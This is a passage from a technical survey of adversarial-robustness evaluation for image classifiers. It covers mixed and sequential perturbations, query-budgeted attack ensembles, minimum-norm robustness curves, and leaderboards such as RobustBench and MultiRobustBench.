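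| ℓ1 | −3 | about 4 | about 1 |
| Two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius and one third of the ℓ1 radius | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is right when the total is positive. The table covers the case where the strong feature is correct, which happens about 98% of the time. The classifier uses only the sign of that feature, so an ℓ1 attacker gains nothing by pushing it further after the sign flips. Each attack alone leaves an average total of about 1, and the classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy against the union. The mixture in the bottom row removes both kinds of evidence completely, so the inputs look the same for both classes and no classifier can get more than 50% of them right.

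This shows that robustness to a union of two norms doesn't guarantee robustness to mixtures, but the data are far simpler than real images. Experiments are needed to measure how much mixtures matter for image classifiers.

### Rotation combined with ℓ∞ noise

Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts is more effective, even against linear classifiers. Halving the radius of the ℓ∞ noise halves the damage it does to a linear classifier, but a shift may do just as much damage when its limit is halved. For example, if moving the picture by one pixel does the most damage, lowering the limit from three pixels to one doesn't weaken the shift attack.

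Tramèr and Boneh's proof relies on this. If a picture again has a margin of 1.1, and the worst ℓ∞ change and the worst shift each lower it by 1.0, neither causes an error alone. But if the worst shift needs only a fifth of the shift budget, the attacker can combine it with four fifths of the ℓ∞ radius. Together they lower the margin by 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is more than enough to cause an error. The proof shows that such inputs exist for a class of linear classifiers, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

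To measure the effect on real networks, Tramèr and Boneh attacked networks that they had trained against both kinds of change with the MAX method. For a given β, they picked random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, ran an ℓ∞ attack with the remaining share of the radius on each moved picture, and kept the worst result. With β = 1/3, for example, the picture could turn by up to 10 degrees and move by one pixel, and the attacker kept two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together, they updated the two changes in alternation. They tested 1,000 pictures in each case:

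| Dataset and kinds of change | Union accuracy | Accuracy under affine attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ with rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 points |

On MNIST, a quarter of the images that withstood each kind of perturbation alone failed under a mixture of the two, as did about 15% on CIFAR-10. All of these accuracies are upper bounds. The rotation results may be particularly loose because the affine attack tried only random rotations, whereas the union test checked every rotation and shift on a grid.

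Tramèr and Boneh read the bottom row as agreeing with the theory for linear classifiers, in which mixing two norms adds nothing. There is still a small drop of 31 pictures. These may have failed because the network isn't exactly linear near them, or because the original ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks missed some adversarial examples inside the union that the new attack found. The accuracies alone can't separate these explanations, but an evaluator could do so by checking whether the successful changes satisfy either of the original limits.

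They didn't test mixtures of norms on MNIST because of the masked gradients there.

### Changes applied in sequence at full strength

An affine attacker must weaken one change to strengthen the other. An attacker could instead apply several changes in sequence, each at full strength, for example by shifting the colours, brightening the picture, rotating it and then adding ℓ∞ noise.

For two norms, this is equivalent to an even affine mixture with both radii doubled. For the linear classifier with a margin of 1.1, the ℓ∞ change lowers the margin by 1.0 and the ℓ1 change by 0.8, so an affine attack can lower it by at most 1.0. Applying both at full strength lowers it by 1.8 and causes an error. The guarantee for linear classifiers therefore depends on the shared budget and doesn't extend to full-strength sequences.

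The order of the changes can matter too. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.90, and the attacker brightens the picture by 0.20 and adds noise of −0.03 to this pixel. Brightening first raises the pixel to its maximum of 1, and the noise then lowers it to 0.97. In the reverse order, the noise lowers it to 0.87 and the brightening raises it to 1, so the noise has no effect. Four kinds of change can be applied in 24 orders, and the attacker has to search for a good order as well as good settings for each change.

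Searching over sequences of perturbations can take a lot of compute. An evaluator who tries ten rotations at each of five brightness levels, and runs 100 iterations of ℓ∞ PGD on each result, needs 10,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. That is slightly more than a full run of AutoAttack, and it covers only one order of the perturbations and a coarse selection of rotations.

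The argument for full-strength sequences is that real conditions can combine. A photograph can be both tilted and badly lit, and neither problem makes the other milder. But several changes that are harmless alone can together make a picture hard for people to recognise. An error on such a picture shows little about the classifier, because the correct label may no longer be clear. Sharing the budget between the changes reduces this risk, but an affine budget is only a convention. Evaluators of sequences therefore need to check the final pictures as well as the limits on each step.

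Many ordinary image changes fall outside a union of norm balls even when applied alone. Brightening every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 5.5 and an ℓ1 norm of 307, all well above the usual limits.

Croce and Hein tested how far training against the three norms carries over to such changes. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with eight other kinds of change, one at a time, including altered patches, artificial fog and snow, and elastic distortion. Training against several norms helped, but the best network trained this way still classified only 15.9% of pictures correctly no matter which of the eight was used, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained against one norm and 0% for an undefended network.

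The benefit also varied by kind of perturbation. Fog lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 47 points, from 94.4% to 47.3%. It lowered the accuracy of the five networks trained against several norms by 44 to 47 points, so their training gave them almost no protection against fog.

### From union accuracy to accuracy under mixtures

Affine attacks include every change in the union, and for norm balls, full-strength sequences include every affine attack. For exact attacks on the same pictures, this gives

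accuracy under full-strength sequences ≤ accuracy under affine attacks ≤ union accuracy.

Accuracy under mixtures is therefore never higher than union accuracy, but it can be much lower. Suppose a classifier makes an error only under one particular change, which is halfway between an allowed ℓ∞ change and an allowed ℓ1 change and outside all three norm limits. Its union accuracy would be 100%, but its accuracy under affine attacks would be zero.

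Real networks are less extreme, and the measured drops varied with the kind of mixture. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, union accuracy was a reasonable guide to accuracy under affine attacks, with a difference of three points on the one network that Tramèr and Boneh tested. For ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts, it was too high by at least 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.2 on MNIST. An evaluator who expects an attacker to combine noise with rotations and shifts therefore has to test the combinations directly. The result is meaningful only if the evaluator also states whether the changes share a budget and, if they don't, in which order the attacker may apply them.

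## Choosing the attacks to combine under a query budget

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, although combining them usually lowers accuracy only slightly more than the best single attack does. Most of its queries therefore guard against the failure of one attack. An evaluator can't tell whether a different mix of attacks would give the same protection with fewer queries, or how far AutoAttack's result is from the best that known attacks could achieve. Several teams have tried to answer these questions by measuring many attacks and using an algorithm to divide the queries among them.

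### Two earlier automatic methods

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) chains attacks so that each starts from the image the previous one produced, and the changes accumulate. If the total change exceeds the radius, the method clips or rescales it before the next attack. A genetic algorithm searches for sequences that lower accuracy the most with the fewest gradient calculations.

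The sequence that Mao and colleagues' method found for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 contains three attacks and takes 800 gradient calculations, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack by their count. On seven defended networks, the sequence reduced accuracy by 0.07 to 0.68 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. It also reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points more than an ensemble of separate attacks that the team built from the same pool, with the same number of gradient calculations. The sequence is itself an aggregate attack, because the method keeps every intermediate image and scores the best of them.

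Chaining attacks had a much larger effect when the total change to the image had no limit. Two defences on a bird-or-bicycle classification task kept nearly 100% accuracy when attacked with only one of three methods: image corruptions, rotations and shifts, or a gradient-free attack. Applying artificial fog twice and then the gradient-free attack reduced the accuracy of both defences to nearly zero.

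*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, which runs its attacks separately. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and iteration count that together break the most new pictures per iteration. On the network and pictures used for construction, the ensemble is guaranteed to break at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the pictures that the best possible ensemble from the same pool could break in the same number of iterations. The proof relies on diminishing returns. Adding an attack to an ensemble can never break more new pictures than adding it to only part of that ensemble, because the other attacks may already have broken some of them.

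Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using two older networks and at most 1,000 iterations, and tested them on 45 defences from RobustBench. In all but one case, AutoAE reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack and the chained attacks did. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.09 points lower with AutoAE than with AutoAttack.

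Both methods choose attacks for a single radius, and neither measures how much the chosen ensemble misses.

### Robust accuracy at every radius

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds its ensembles from minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that causes an error. The robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of pictures x with d(x) > ε, where d(x) is the size of the smallest successful change the attack found. One run per picture therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy against radius. If the distances for four pictures are 2, 4, 6 and 8 brightness levels, robust accuracy is 100% at a radius of 1, 75% at 3, 50% at 5, 25% at 7 and zero from 8 on.

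To combine several minimum-norm attacks, an evaluator keeps the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting robust-accuracy curve for a whole pool of attacks the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve the pool can produce, but still an upper bound on the true curve.

They take the idea from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, who tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with at most 2,000 queries per picture. Each attack gets a score for how close its curve comes to the frontier, which Scionis's team calls the Attack Optimality Index:

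index = (C · r − area under the attack's curve) / (C · r − area under the frontier).

Here C is the accuracy on unaltered images and r is the radius at which the frontier first reaches zero. Both areas cover radii from 0 to r. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial example below r scores 0%.

The area under a curve is also the average distance over the test pictures, where a picture the network misclassifies without an attack counts as 0 and any distance above r counts as r. In the example with four pictures, suppose the distances 2, 4, 6 and 8 are the frontier. Their average is 5, C is 1 and r is 8. An attack that finds distances 6, 4, 8 and 8 averages 6.5, so its index is (8 − 6.5)/(8 − 5), or 50%.

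No attack in Cinà and colleagues' comparison matched the frontier on every network. On CIFAR-10, the best single attacks averaged 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞, so combinations could do better, particularly under ℓ1 and ℓ2.

The benchmark also showed large differences between implementations of the same attack. The original code for APGD scored 90.9% under ℓ1, but the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller radii. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2 with the cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 95.9% with the DLR loss.

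### Buying the largest gain per query

Giving every attack the same number of queries can waste part of a fixed budget, because some attacks stop making progress early and others keep finding adversarial examples that other attacks have already found. Scionis and colleagues use a greedy rule much like AutoAE's. At each step, the algorithm considers every way of adding an attack, or giving more queries to one already chosen, that fits the remaining budget. It takes the option with the largest gain in the index per extra query.

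Suppose that the ensemble for the four pictures holds only attack B, which found the distances 6, 4, 8 and 8 with 100 queries. The algorithm can add attack A with 300 or 500 queries, or attack C with 600:

| Ensemble | Smallest distances | Average | Index | Gain per 100 extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6, 4, 8, 8 | 6.5 | 50% | |
| B and A (300 queries) | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 5.5 | 83.3% | 11.1 points |
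| B and A (500 queries) | 2, 4, 7, 8 | 5.25 | 91.7% | 8.3 points |
| B and C (600 queries) | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 100% | 8.3 points |

The algorithm adds A with 300 queries. It then raises A to 500, which gains 8.3 points for 200 more queries, or 4.2 per hundred. Adding C instead would gain 16.7 points for 600 queries, or 2.8 per hundred.

If the total budget is 700 queries, the algorithm then has 100 left, which is too few to run C, so it stops at 91.7%. B and C together would have reached 100% with exactly 700 queries. The greedy rule can therefore miss the best ensemble, but checking every allocation is impossible with a realistic pool because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Scionis's team presents the rule as a heuristic.

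The real procedure averages the gain over all the networks used for construction. Each attack can receive up to 1,000 queries per run, in steps of 100. The pool also includes up to five random restarts of an attack and, as in AutoAttack, nine targeted runs. Under ℓ∞ there are four basic attacks, so running every variant at full length takes up to about 60,000 queries per image. The team has to do this once for each network used in construction, while later evaluators run only the chosen ensemble.

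### A minimum-norm version of APGD

The pool contains a new attack, APGDmin. APGD normally works at one radius, so Cinà's team turned it into a minimum-norm attack by running it repeatedly at different radii. APGDmin did well, but under ℓ1 on ImageNet it took three times as long as another attack with almost the same score.

APGDmin changes the radius during a single run. It first uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. For the made-up three-input classifier from the earlier sections, the loss was −0.2020 and the gradient (2, 0.2, −1). If the loss were linear, an ℓ∞ change of 0.2020/3.2 = 0.063 would reach the boundary, close to the true minimum of 0.0667. When an iteration produces an adversarial example, the attack shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far; otherwise it enlarges the radius. These adjustments become smaller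 over the run, and the step size changes in proportion to the radius. At checkpoints, APGDmin returns to the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation, whereas APGD returns to the image with the highest loss.

The algorithm gave APGDmin most of the queries under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. With a total of 12,000 queries per picture, it divided them as follows:

| Norm | APGDmin | Primal-dual attacks | Fast Minimum-Norm | ALMA | σ-zero |
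|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 3,200 | 300 | – | 8,500 |
| ℓ1 | 9,000 | 2,700 | 300 | 0 | – |
| ℓ2 | 2,900 | 6,100 | 0 | 3,000 | – |
| ℓ∞ | 7,500 | 3,500 | 1,000 | – | – |

A dash means the pool has no version of the attack for that norm. As they run, the primal-dual attacks and ALMA adjust how much weight they give to causing an error versus keeping the change small.

The DDN attack had topped AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking, but the algorithm allocated it no queries. A high individual score doesn't make an attack useful in an ensemble if the other members find equally small changes with fewer queries.

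### Comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13. The budgets were 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later.

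The table gives average indices on the 13 held-out networks:

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Networks on which 12,000 queries match or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

The advantage is less uniform than it looks from the counts. Under ℓ2 the average gain is 2.4 points, and on one ImageNet network it is 4.7. Under ℓ∞ the average gain is only 0.3 points, because AutoAttack was already close to the frontier. For ℓ0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the ensembles with 12,000 queries scored between 98.1% and 99.8%.

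The average index on the held-out networks was within 0.4 points of the average on the construction networks, so the choice of attacks carried over well. But 12 of the 13 held-out networks were trained against ℓ∞ and the other against ℓ0, so the method was not tested on held-out networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2.

### Is the index a fair test?

The frontier in the denominator comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and AutoAttack isn't in that pool. An ensemble can therefore approach 100% by matching the best results in the pool. If AutoAttack finds a smaller perturbation than every attack in the pool, the frontier doesn't move, so an outside attack could even score above 100%. The researchers who assembled the pool also contributed the attack that receives three quarters of the ℓ1 queries, though AutoAttack likewise relies on two versions of its own creators' attack, APGD.

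AutoAttack's index is also approximate, because AutoAttack reports accuracy at one radius. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii for each network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below the line between two measured points, the line overstates accuracy and makes AutoAttack look weaker. If accuracy is 40% at a radius of 4 and 10% at a radius of 8, the line gives 25% at 6, but the real figure might be 20%. The error goes the other way where the curve is above the line. These errors could matter under ℓ∞, where the difference in the index is 0.3 points.

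A comparison at the usual radii avoids both problems, because it needs neither a frontier nor interpolation. It does favour AutoAttack, which was designed for a single radius. The next table compares it with the ensembles of 12,000 queries on the held-out networks:

| Norm | Average robust accuracy, relative to AutoAttack | Networks on which the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack | AutoAttack's average queries per picture |
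|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 | about 1,600 |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 | about 4,300 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 | about 5,100 |

Under ℓ2, the ensemble is stronger than AutoAttack even with 4,000 queries, slightly fewer than AutoAttack's average. It left accuracy about one point lower and was at least as strong on all 13 networks. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is marginally stronger and uses less than half as many queries. Under ℓ1, the ensemble needs a large budget to beat AutoAttack. With 4,000 queries, it left accuracy 0.9 points higher than AutoAttack did with 1,600.

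AutoAttack saves queries by stopping at the first error. A minimum-norm attack has to keep searching after the first error because a smaller change may also work, but its results cover every radius.

AutoAttack's weakness under ℓ2 seems to depend on how the network was trained. On the four networks in the construction group that were trained against ℓ2, the two methods' accuracies at a radius of 0.5 differ by at most 0.1 points. The larger differences are on networks trained against ℓ∞. Union evaluations may be affected because they routinely test networks in norms they weren't trained for. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was lower under ℓ2 than under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, so the ℓ2 accuracy was the upper limit on union accuracy. The ensemble reduced it from 20.3% to 15.5%.

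Every attack in the pool uses gradients, so none of these comparisons test what a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would add. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles don't evaluate defences with masked gradients faithfully. On such a network, the whole frontier could be far too high, and an index near 100% would not reveal the error.

This also limits a shortcut they propose. Suppose an established defence has a curve from 12,000 queries, and a new defence's curve from 4,000 queries already lies below it. More queries can only lower the new curve, so the evaluator can reject the new defence early and save 8,000 queries per picture. The comparison correctly predicts which defence will score lower with the full ensemble. It doesn't prove that the established defence is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound, which a better attack might lower.

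### Rankings that change with the radius

One reason to measure the whole curve is that two networks' curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by AutoAttack accuracy at ten radii. Across these radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

Some of these changes in ranking are expected, because as the radius approaches zero, networks are ranked by their accuracy on unaltered images, which adversarial training often lowers while increasing robustness. Changes above the usual radius are stronger evidence that a standard ranking is incomplete. Under ℓ∞, the team found only one pair of networks whose order reversed above that radius, so nearly all the ℓ∞ changes happened at smaller radii.

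Which of two networks is more robust to ℓ2 attacks can depend on the radius. At radius 0.5, an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 70.3% accuracy, while a network that Maini and colleagues trained against three norms kept 58.9%. At larger radii, the order reversed.

### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defences without choosing a radius, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with a defence frontier. For each image, they measure the smallest change that fools each network and keep the largest of these distances. The frontier describes an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network in the group. The Defense Optimality Index is the area under a network's curve divided by the area under the frontier, which equals the network's average distance divided by the frontier's.

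Averaging over radii can give a higher score to a network that is less robust at the radius of interest. Suppose network A has distances of 2 and 12 on two pictures and network B has 6 and 6. The defence frontier is 6 and 12, with an average of 9, so A scores 7/9, or 78%, and B scores 6/9, or 67%. At a radius of 5, however, B gets both pictures right and A only one. The index gives equal weight to every radius up to the largest distance in the group, including radii that may be irrelevant to a particular use. Scionis's team therefore advises evaluators to look at the part of the curve that matters to them.

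The index was fairly stable as the budget grew. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the networks ranked in the same order with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The index still depends on which networks are compared, since adding one can raise the frontier and lower the other networks' scores.

Scionis and colleagues calculate the index separately for each norm and never combine the results. MultiRobustBench, by contrast, combines nine kinds of attack into an average and a worst-case ranking. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show how much the norms disagree. The table gives each network's index and its rank among 20, then its lowest robust accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at the usual radii:

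| Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 36.0 (13th) | 25.5 (14th) | 54.2 (16th) | 87.7 (1st) | 7.8% |
| ℓ1 | 63.4 (3rd) | 81.9 (1st) | 73.9 (3rd) | 43.3 (16th) | 35.7% |
| ℓ2 | 50.1 (5th) | 64.1 (2nd) | 82.0 (1st) | 54.5 (12th) | 43.6% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6 (2nd) | 60.0 (3rd) | 60.4 (7th) | 45.6 (15th) | 36.0% |

The network that ranks first under ℓ∞ has a union accuracy of at most 7.8%. Neither the indices nor the upper limits in the last column show which of the other three networks has the highest union accuracy.

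The distances behind the indices would show whether each picture is robust to the union, if the evaluator attacks the same pictures in every norm. A picture is robust to the union if its ℓ∞ distance is above 8/255, its ℓ2 distance above 0.5 and its ℓ1 distance above 12. A picture with distances of 10/255, 0.7 and 9 fails because of ℓ1, but it would pass if the ℓ1 radius were 8. Running the largest ensemble in three norms takes 36,000 queries per picture, compared with at most 29,181 for three runs of AutoAttack. The extra queries would let the evaluator compute union accuracy for any combination of radii from the stored distances, whereas the AutoAttack runs give it for only one.

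## Why evaluations usually run one aggregate attack at a time

Most defences target changes bounded in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and their designers usually test them with one ensemble of attacks, in one norm, at one radius. Some of the reasons for this are good, but none justifies leaving out the other norms when the claim is about security.

### RobustBench's separate leaderboards

Croce and colleagues keep a separate RobustBench leaderboard for each combination of dataset, norm and radius. They admit only the kinds of network that AutoAttack handles best, and run it on each of them in the leaderboard's own norm. Their list of downloadable networks leaves out a few leaderboard entries. On 22 May 2026 it had these leaders:

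| Dataset, norm and radius | Defended networks | Leading network trained by | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | Wang and colleagues | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 29 | Xu and colleagues | 78.62% | 59.68% |

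Of these 162 networks, 142 are in the ℓ∞ tables. There is no table for ℓ1 or for a union of norms. Other tables cover common corruptions such as fog and blur, but these measure average accuracy without an attacker. No entry is dated after 2024, so more robust networks may exist.

The network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy doesn't lead the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. Bunzel reports that this network has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The only listed network with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images is in second place, with 73.10% under attack. The leaderboard seems to use the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found, so a stronger attack probably lowered this network's score by 2.2 points and moved it from first place to second.

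A method can also do well on two leaderboards without any single network doing well on both. Wang and colleagues rank first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and fifth under ℓ∞, but with two different networks. The leaderboards don't show how either network performs under the other norm.

### Testing a defence in the norm it was trained for

Croce and colleagues give two reasons for this structure. They began with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because these were the most studied norms, and they test each network in the threat model used to train it. They also cite Carlini, who criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences in threat models other than the ones used in training.

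Testing a network against the kind of attack it was trained to resist is the right way to check its designers' claim. But someone who wants to deploy the network needs to know what an attacker could do to it, including anything the designers made no claim about.

The popularity of ℓ∞ may also be self-sustaining, although this is an inference from the rankings. Training against several norms usually lowers ℓ∞ accuracy. The ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained further with extreme norms lost 3.8 points. A loss of that size would move the network of Carmon and colleagues from 35th to 56th on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, a network trained against three norms ranked 15th of 20 under ℓ∞. Designers who want to rank high on an existing leaderboard therefore have little reason to train for the union.

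The software also makes it easiest to test a single norm. Croce and colleagues provide a function that tests a network in one norm at one radius, and their form for new entries has room for one radius and one AutoAttack accuracy.

### Radii without a common scale

A union score needs a radius for each norm, and no rule determines which ℓ1 radius is equivalent to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. This is a plausible reason to avoid union scores, but it too is an inference.

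Researchers choose different radii. Several well-known CIFAR-10 networks were trained with an ℓ1 radius of about 7.8 instead of the usual 12. Jin and colleagues used two sets of radii, and the union accuracy of MAX training differs by about 21 points between them. Two papers could therefore report very different union accuracies for equally good defences.

The word "union" has more than one meaning. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of AutoAttack accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. For a network with 50% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 70% under ℓ2, that average is 60%, but the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks can't exceed 50%.

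These problems don't rule out a union leaderboard. The ℓ∞ radius is also a convention, and RobustBench handles this by fixing one value per dataset. It could also fix a radius for each of three norms on CIFAR-10, where several teams already use 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

An evaluator could also choose radii of equal difficulty. Dai and colleagues measure an attack's difficulty by the error rate of a small network trained against that attack. If the ℓ∞ specialist makes errors on 50% of pictures at 8/255, the evaluator could choose the ℓ1 radius at which an ℓ1 specialist also makes errors on 50%. But the radii would change whenever training methods improved, and perturbations that are equally difficult for a network might not be equally visible to people.

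### When one norm decides the whole score

Dai and colleagues object that a single hard attack can limit union accuracy. If even the best possible network does no better than guessing under one attack, then with ten classes every network's union accuracy is about 10% at most, however well it resists the other attacks. They raise this as a flaw in the measure, not as a reason to test one norm.

At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, networks trained for a single norm have kept about 60% accuracy under ℓ1, 74% under ℓ∞ and 85% under ℓ2. So when an ℓ∞-trained network has a union accuracy of 8%, the cause is its weakness under ℓ1 rather than a test that no network could pass.

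A union score can still leave out useful information. The ResNet-18 trained only against ℓ∞ has 7.7% union accuracy but 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞. A leaderboard that ranked ℓ∞-trained networks by union accuracy would mostly rank them by their ℓ1 accuracy, so it would also need to show the accuracy under each norm.

### The cost of three norms

Running the full AutoAttack in three norms takes up to three times as many queries as running it in one. The difference matters for large networks, but evaluators can use a smaller attack. For example, Croce and Hein ran only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks because they had to test very large networks in three norms.

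The two APGD attacks take 2,000 queries per norm, or 6,000 for all three norms, which is 38% fewer than the full AutoAttack takes in one norm. Saving compute is a stated reason for using fewer attacks, but it can't alone explain why evaluators test only one norm. Using only the APGD attacks also gives weaker protection against masked gradients, because it leaves out Square Attack.

An evaluator who needs only the union score can save more computation by running the attacks one norm at a time, starting with the norm in which the network is weakest, and skipping images that an earlier attack has already broken. After the ℓ1 attack on the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, the other two attacks would have to run on only one image in 13.

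Computing time is a stronger reason for training. Most multi-norm methods take extra time to train, which probably discourages designers from producing networks worth testing in three norms, although extreme-norm training avoids most of that extra time.

### When a second ensemble in the same norm adds little

Evaluators also tend to run only one ensemble per norm. A second ensemble adds little if few of the images that survive the first are vulnerable, or if its attacks search in much the same way.

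Additional attacks have gained very little against ordinary adversarially trained networks tested in the norm they were trained on. They lowered the accuracy of RobustBench's three leading CIFAR-10 networks in 2021 by at most 0.06 points. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently does better with similar compute.

A second ensemble is more useful when the network has unusual components or when the test uses a norm the network wasn't trained for. The network that probably lost first place on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list has an extra step, added after training, that makes its internal features sparser and may make gradients less useful. On a group of networks trained almost entirely against ℓ∞, the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did.

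An evaluator with time to run two attack ensembles will usually learn more by running the second in a different norm, because an ℓ∞-trained network can lose tens of percentage points of robust accuracy there.

### Attackers who don't keep to one norm

The main argument against single-norm evaluation is that real attackers can choose any change that works. Croce and Hein argue that safety-critical systems must be robust in all the norms at once. Dai and colleagues add that a defender may not know which kinds of change an attacker will use.

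High accuracy against attacks in one norm is also weak evidence of accuracy under other kinds of change. In the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network gets 74.4% right, while three ℓ∞-trained networks get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the corruptions in the benchmark. Even so, a designer who looked only at the ℓ∞ scores would not know that the defence had made the network less accurate in fog.

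Single-norm tests have uses outside security. Croce and colleagues list several, including research on transfer learning and on explaining what networks have learned. A researcher comparing two training methods may also need a simple, fixed test more than a realistic attacker. A single-norm score is adequate for those purposes, but it doesn't show that a network is safe from attack.

### MultiRobustBench

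MultiRobustBench, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, covers a much wider range of changes than a union of norms. Its nine types of attack are:

- ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes
- ReColor, which shifts the picture's colours
- StAdv, which moves each pixel slightly
- elastic attacks, which distort shapes smoothly
- two JPEG attacks, which alter the picture in its compressed form, with limits in ℓ1 and ℓ∞
- changes limited by LPIPS, a distance based on another network's internal features that matches human perception better than ℓp norms do.

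The benchmark tests 16 networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, which took 2,880 evaluations. The ℓ∞ radii go up to 0.1, about three times the usual radius, and the ℓ2 radii go up to 2.5, five times the usual one. None of the networks had trained against all nine types, so the benchmark also tests resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

**The competitiveness ratio** compares a network with a specialist. For each attack, Dai and colleagues trained three copies of a ResNet-18 against that attack and averaged their accuracies. The ratio is

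100 × (accuracy of the tested network) / (average accuracy of the specialists).

If a network keeps 30% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack and the specialists keep 60%, its ratio is 50. An invented network might have these results:

| Attack | Specialists | Tested network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, usual radius | 50% | 55% | 110 |
| ℓ∞, very large radius | 12% | 9% | 75 |
| ℓ1 | 60% | 30% | 50 |
| Elastic | 40% | 2% | 5 |

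The average ratio is 60 and the lowest is 5. A ratio can exceed 100 because a large network may beat the small specialists. In the second row, the network's accuracy is 9%, but the specialists do only slightly better, so dividing by their accuracy keeps this attack from lowering the network's rating much. Dai and colleagues weight all 180 attacks equally and include accuracy on unaltered pictures as one more case.

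**The stability constant** measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Dai and colleagues pair each attack the network saw in training with every attack whose specialists have a similar error rate (within three percentage points). For each pair, they divide the difference in the tested network's accuracy by the difference in the specialists' error rates. The stability constant is the largest of these ratios, and lower is better.

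Suppose a network keeps 70% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack it trained against and 40% under an elastic attack, a gap of 30 points. If the specialists' error rates are 31% and 32%, the result for this pair is 30/1 = 30. If they are 31% and 31.1%, the result is 30/0.1 = 300.

The top three networks in each of the two rankings were:

| Place | Trained against | Ratio | Stability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
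| Average, 1st | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with extra data | 67.76 | 1,901.25 |
| Average, 2nd | ℓ2, with a million synthetic pictures | 65.44 | 457.71 |
| Average, 3rd | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 63.54 | 1,494.00 |
| Worst case, 1st | LPIPS, with a penalty on varying outputs | 3.30 | 4,947.00 |
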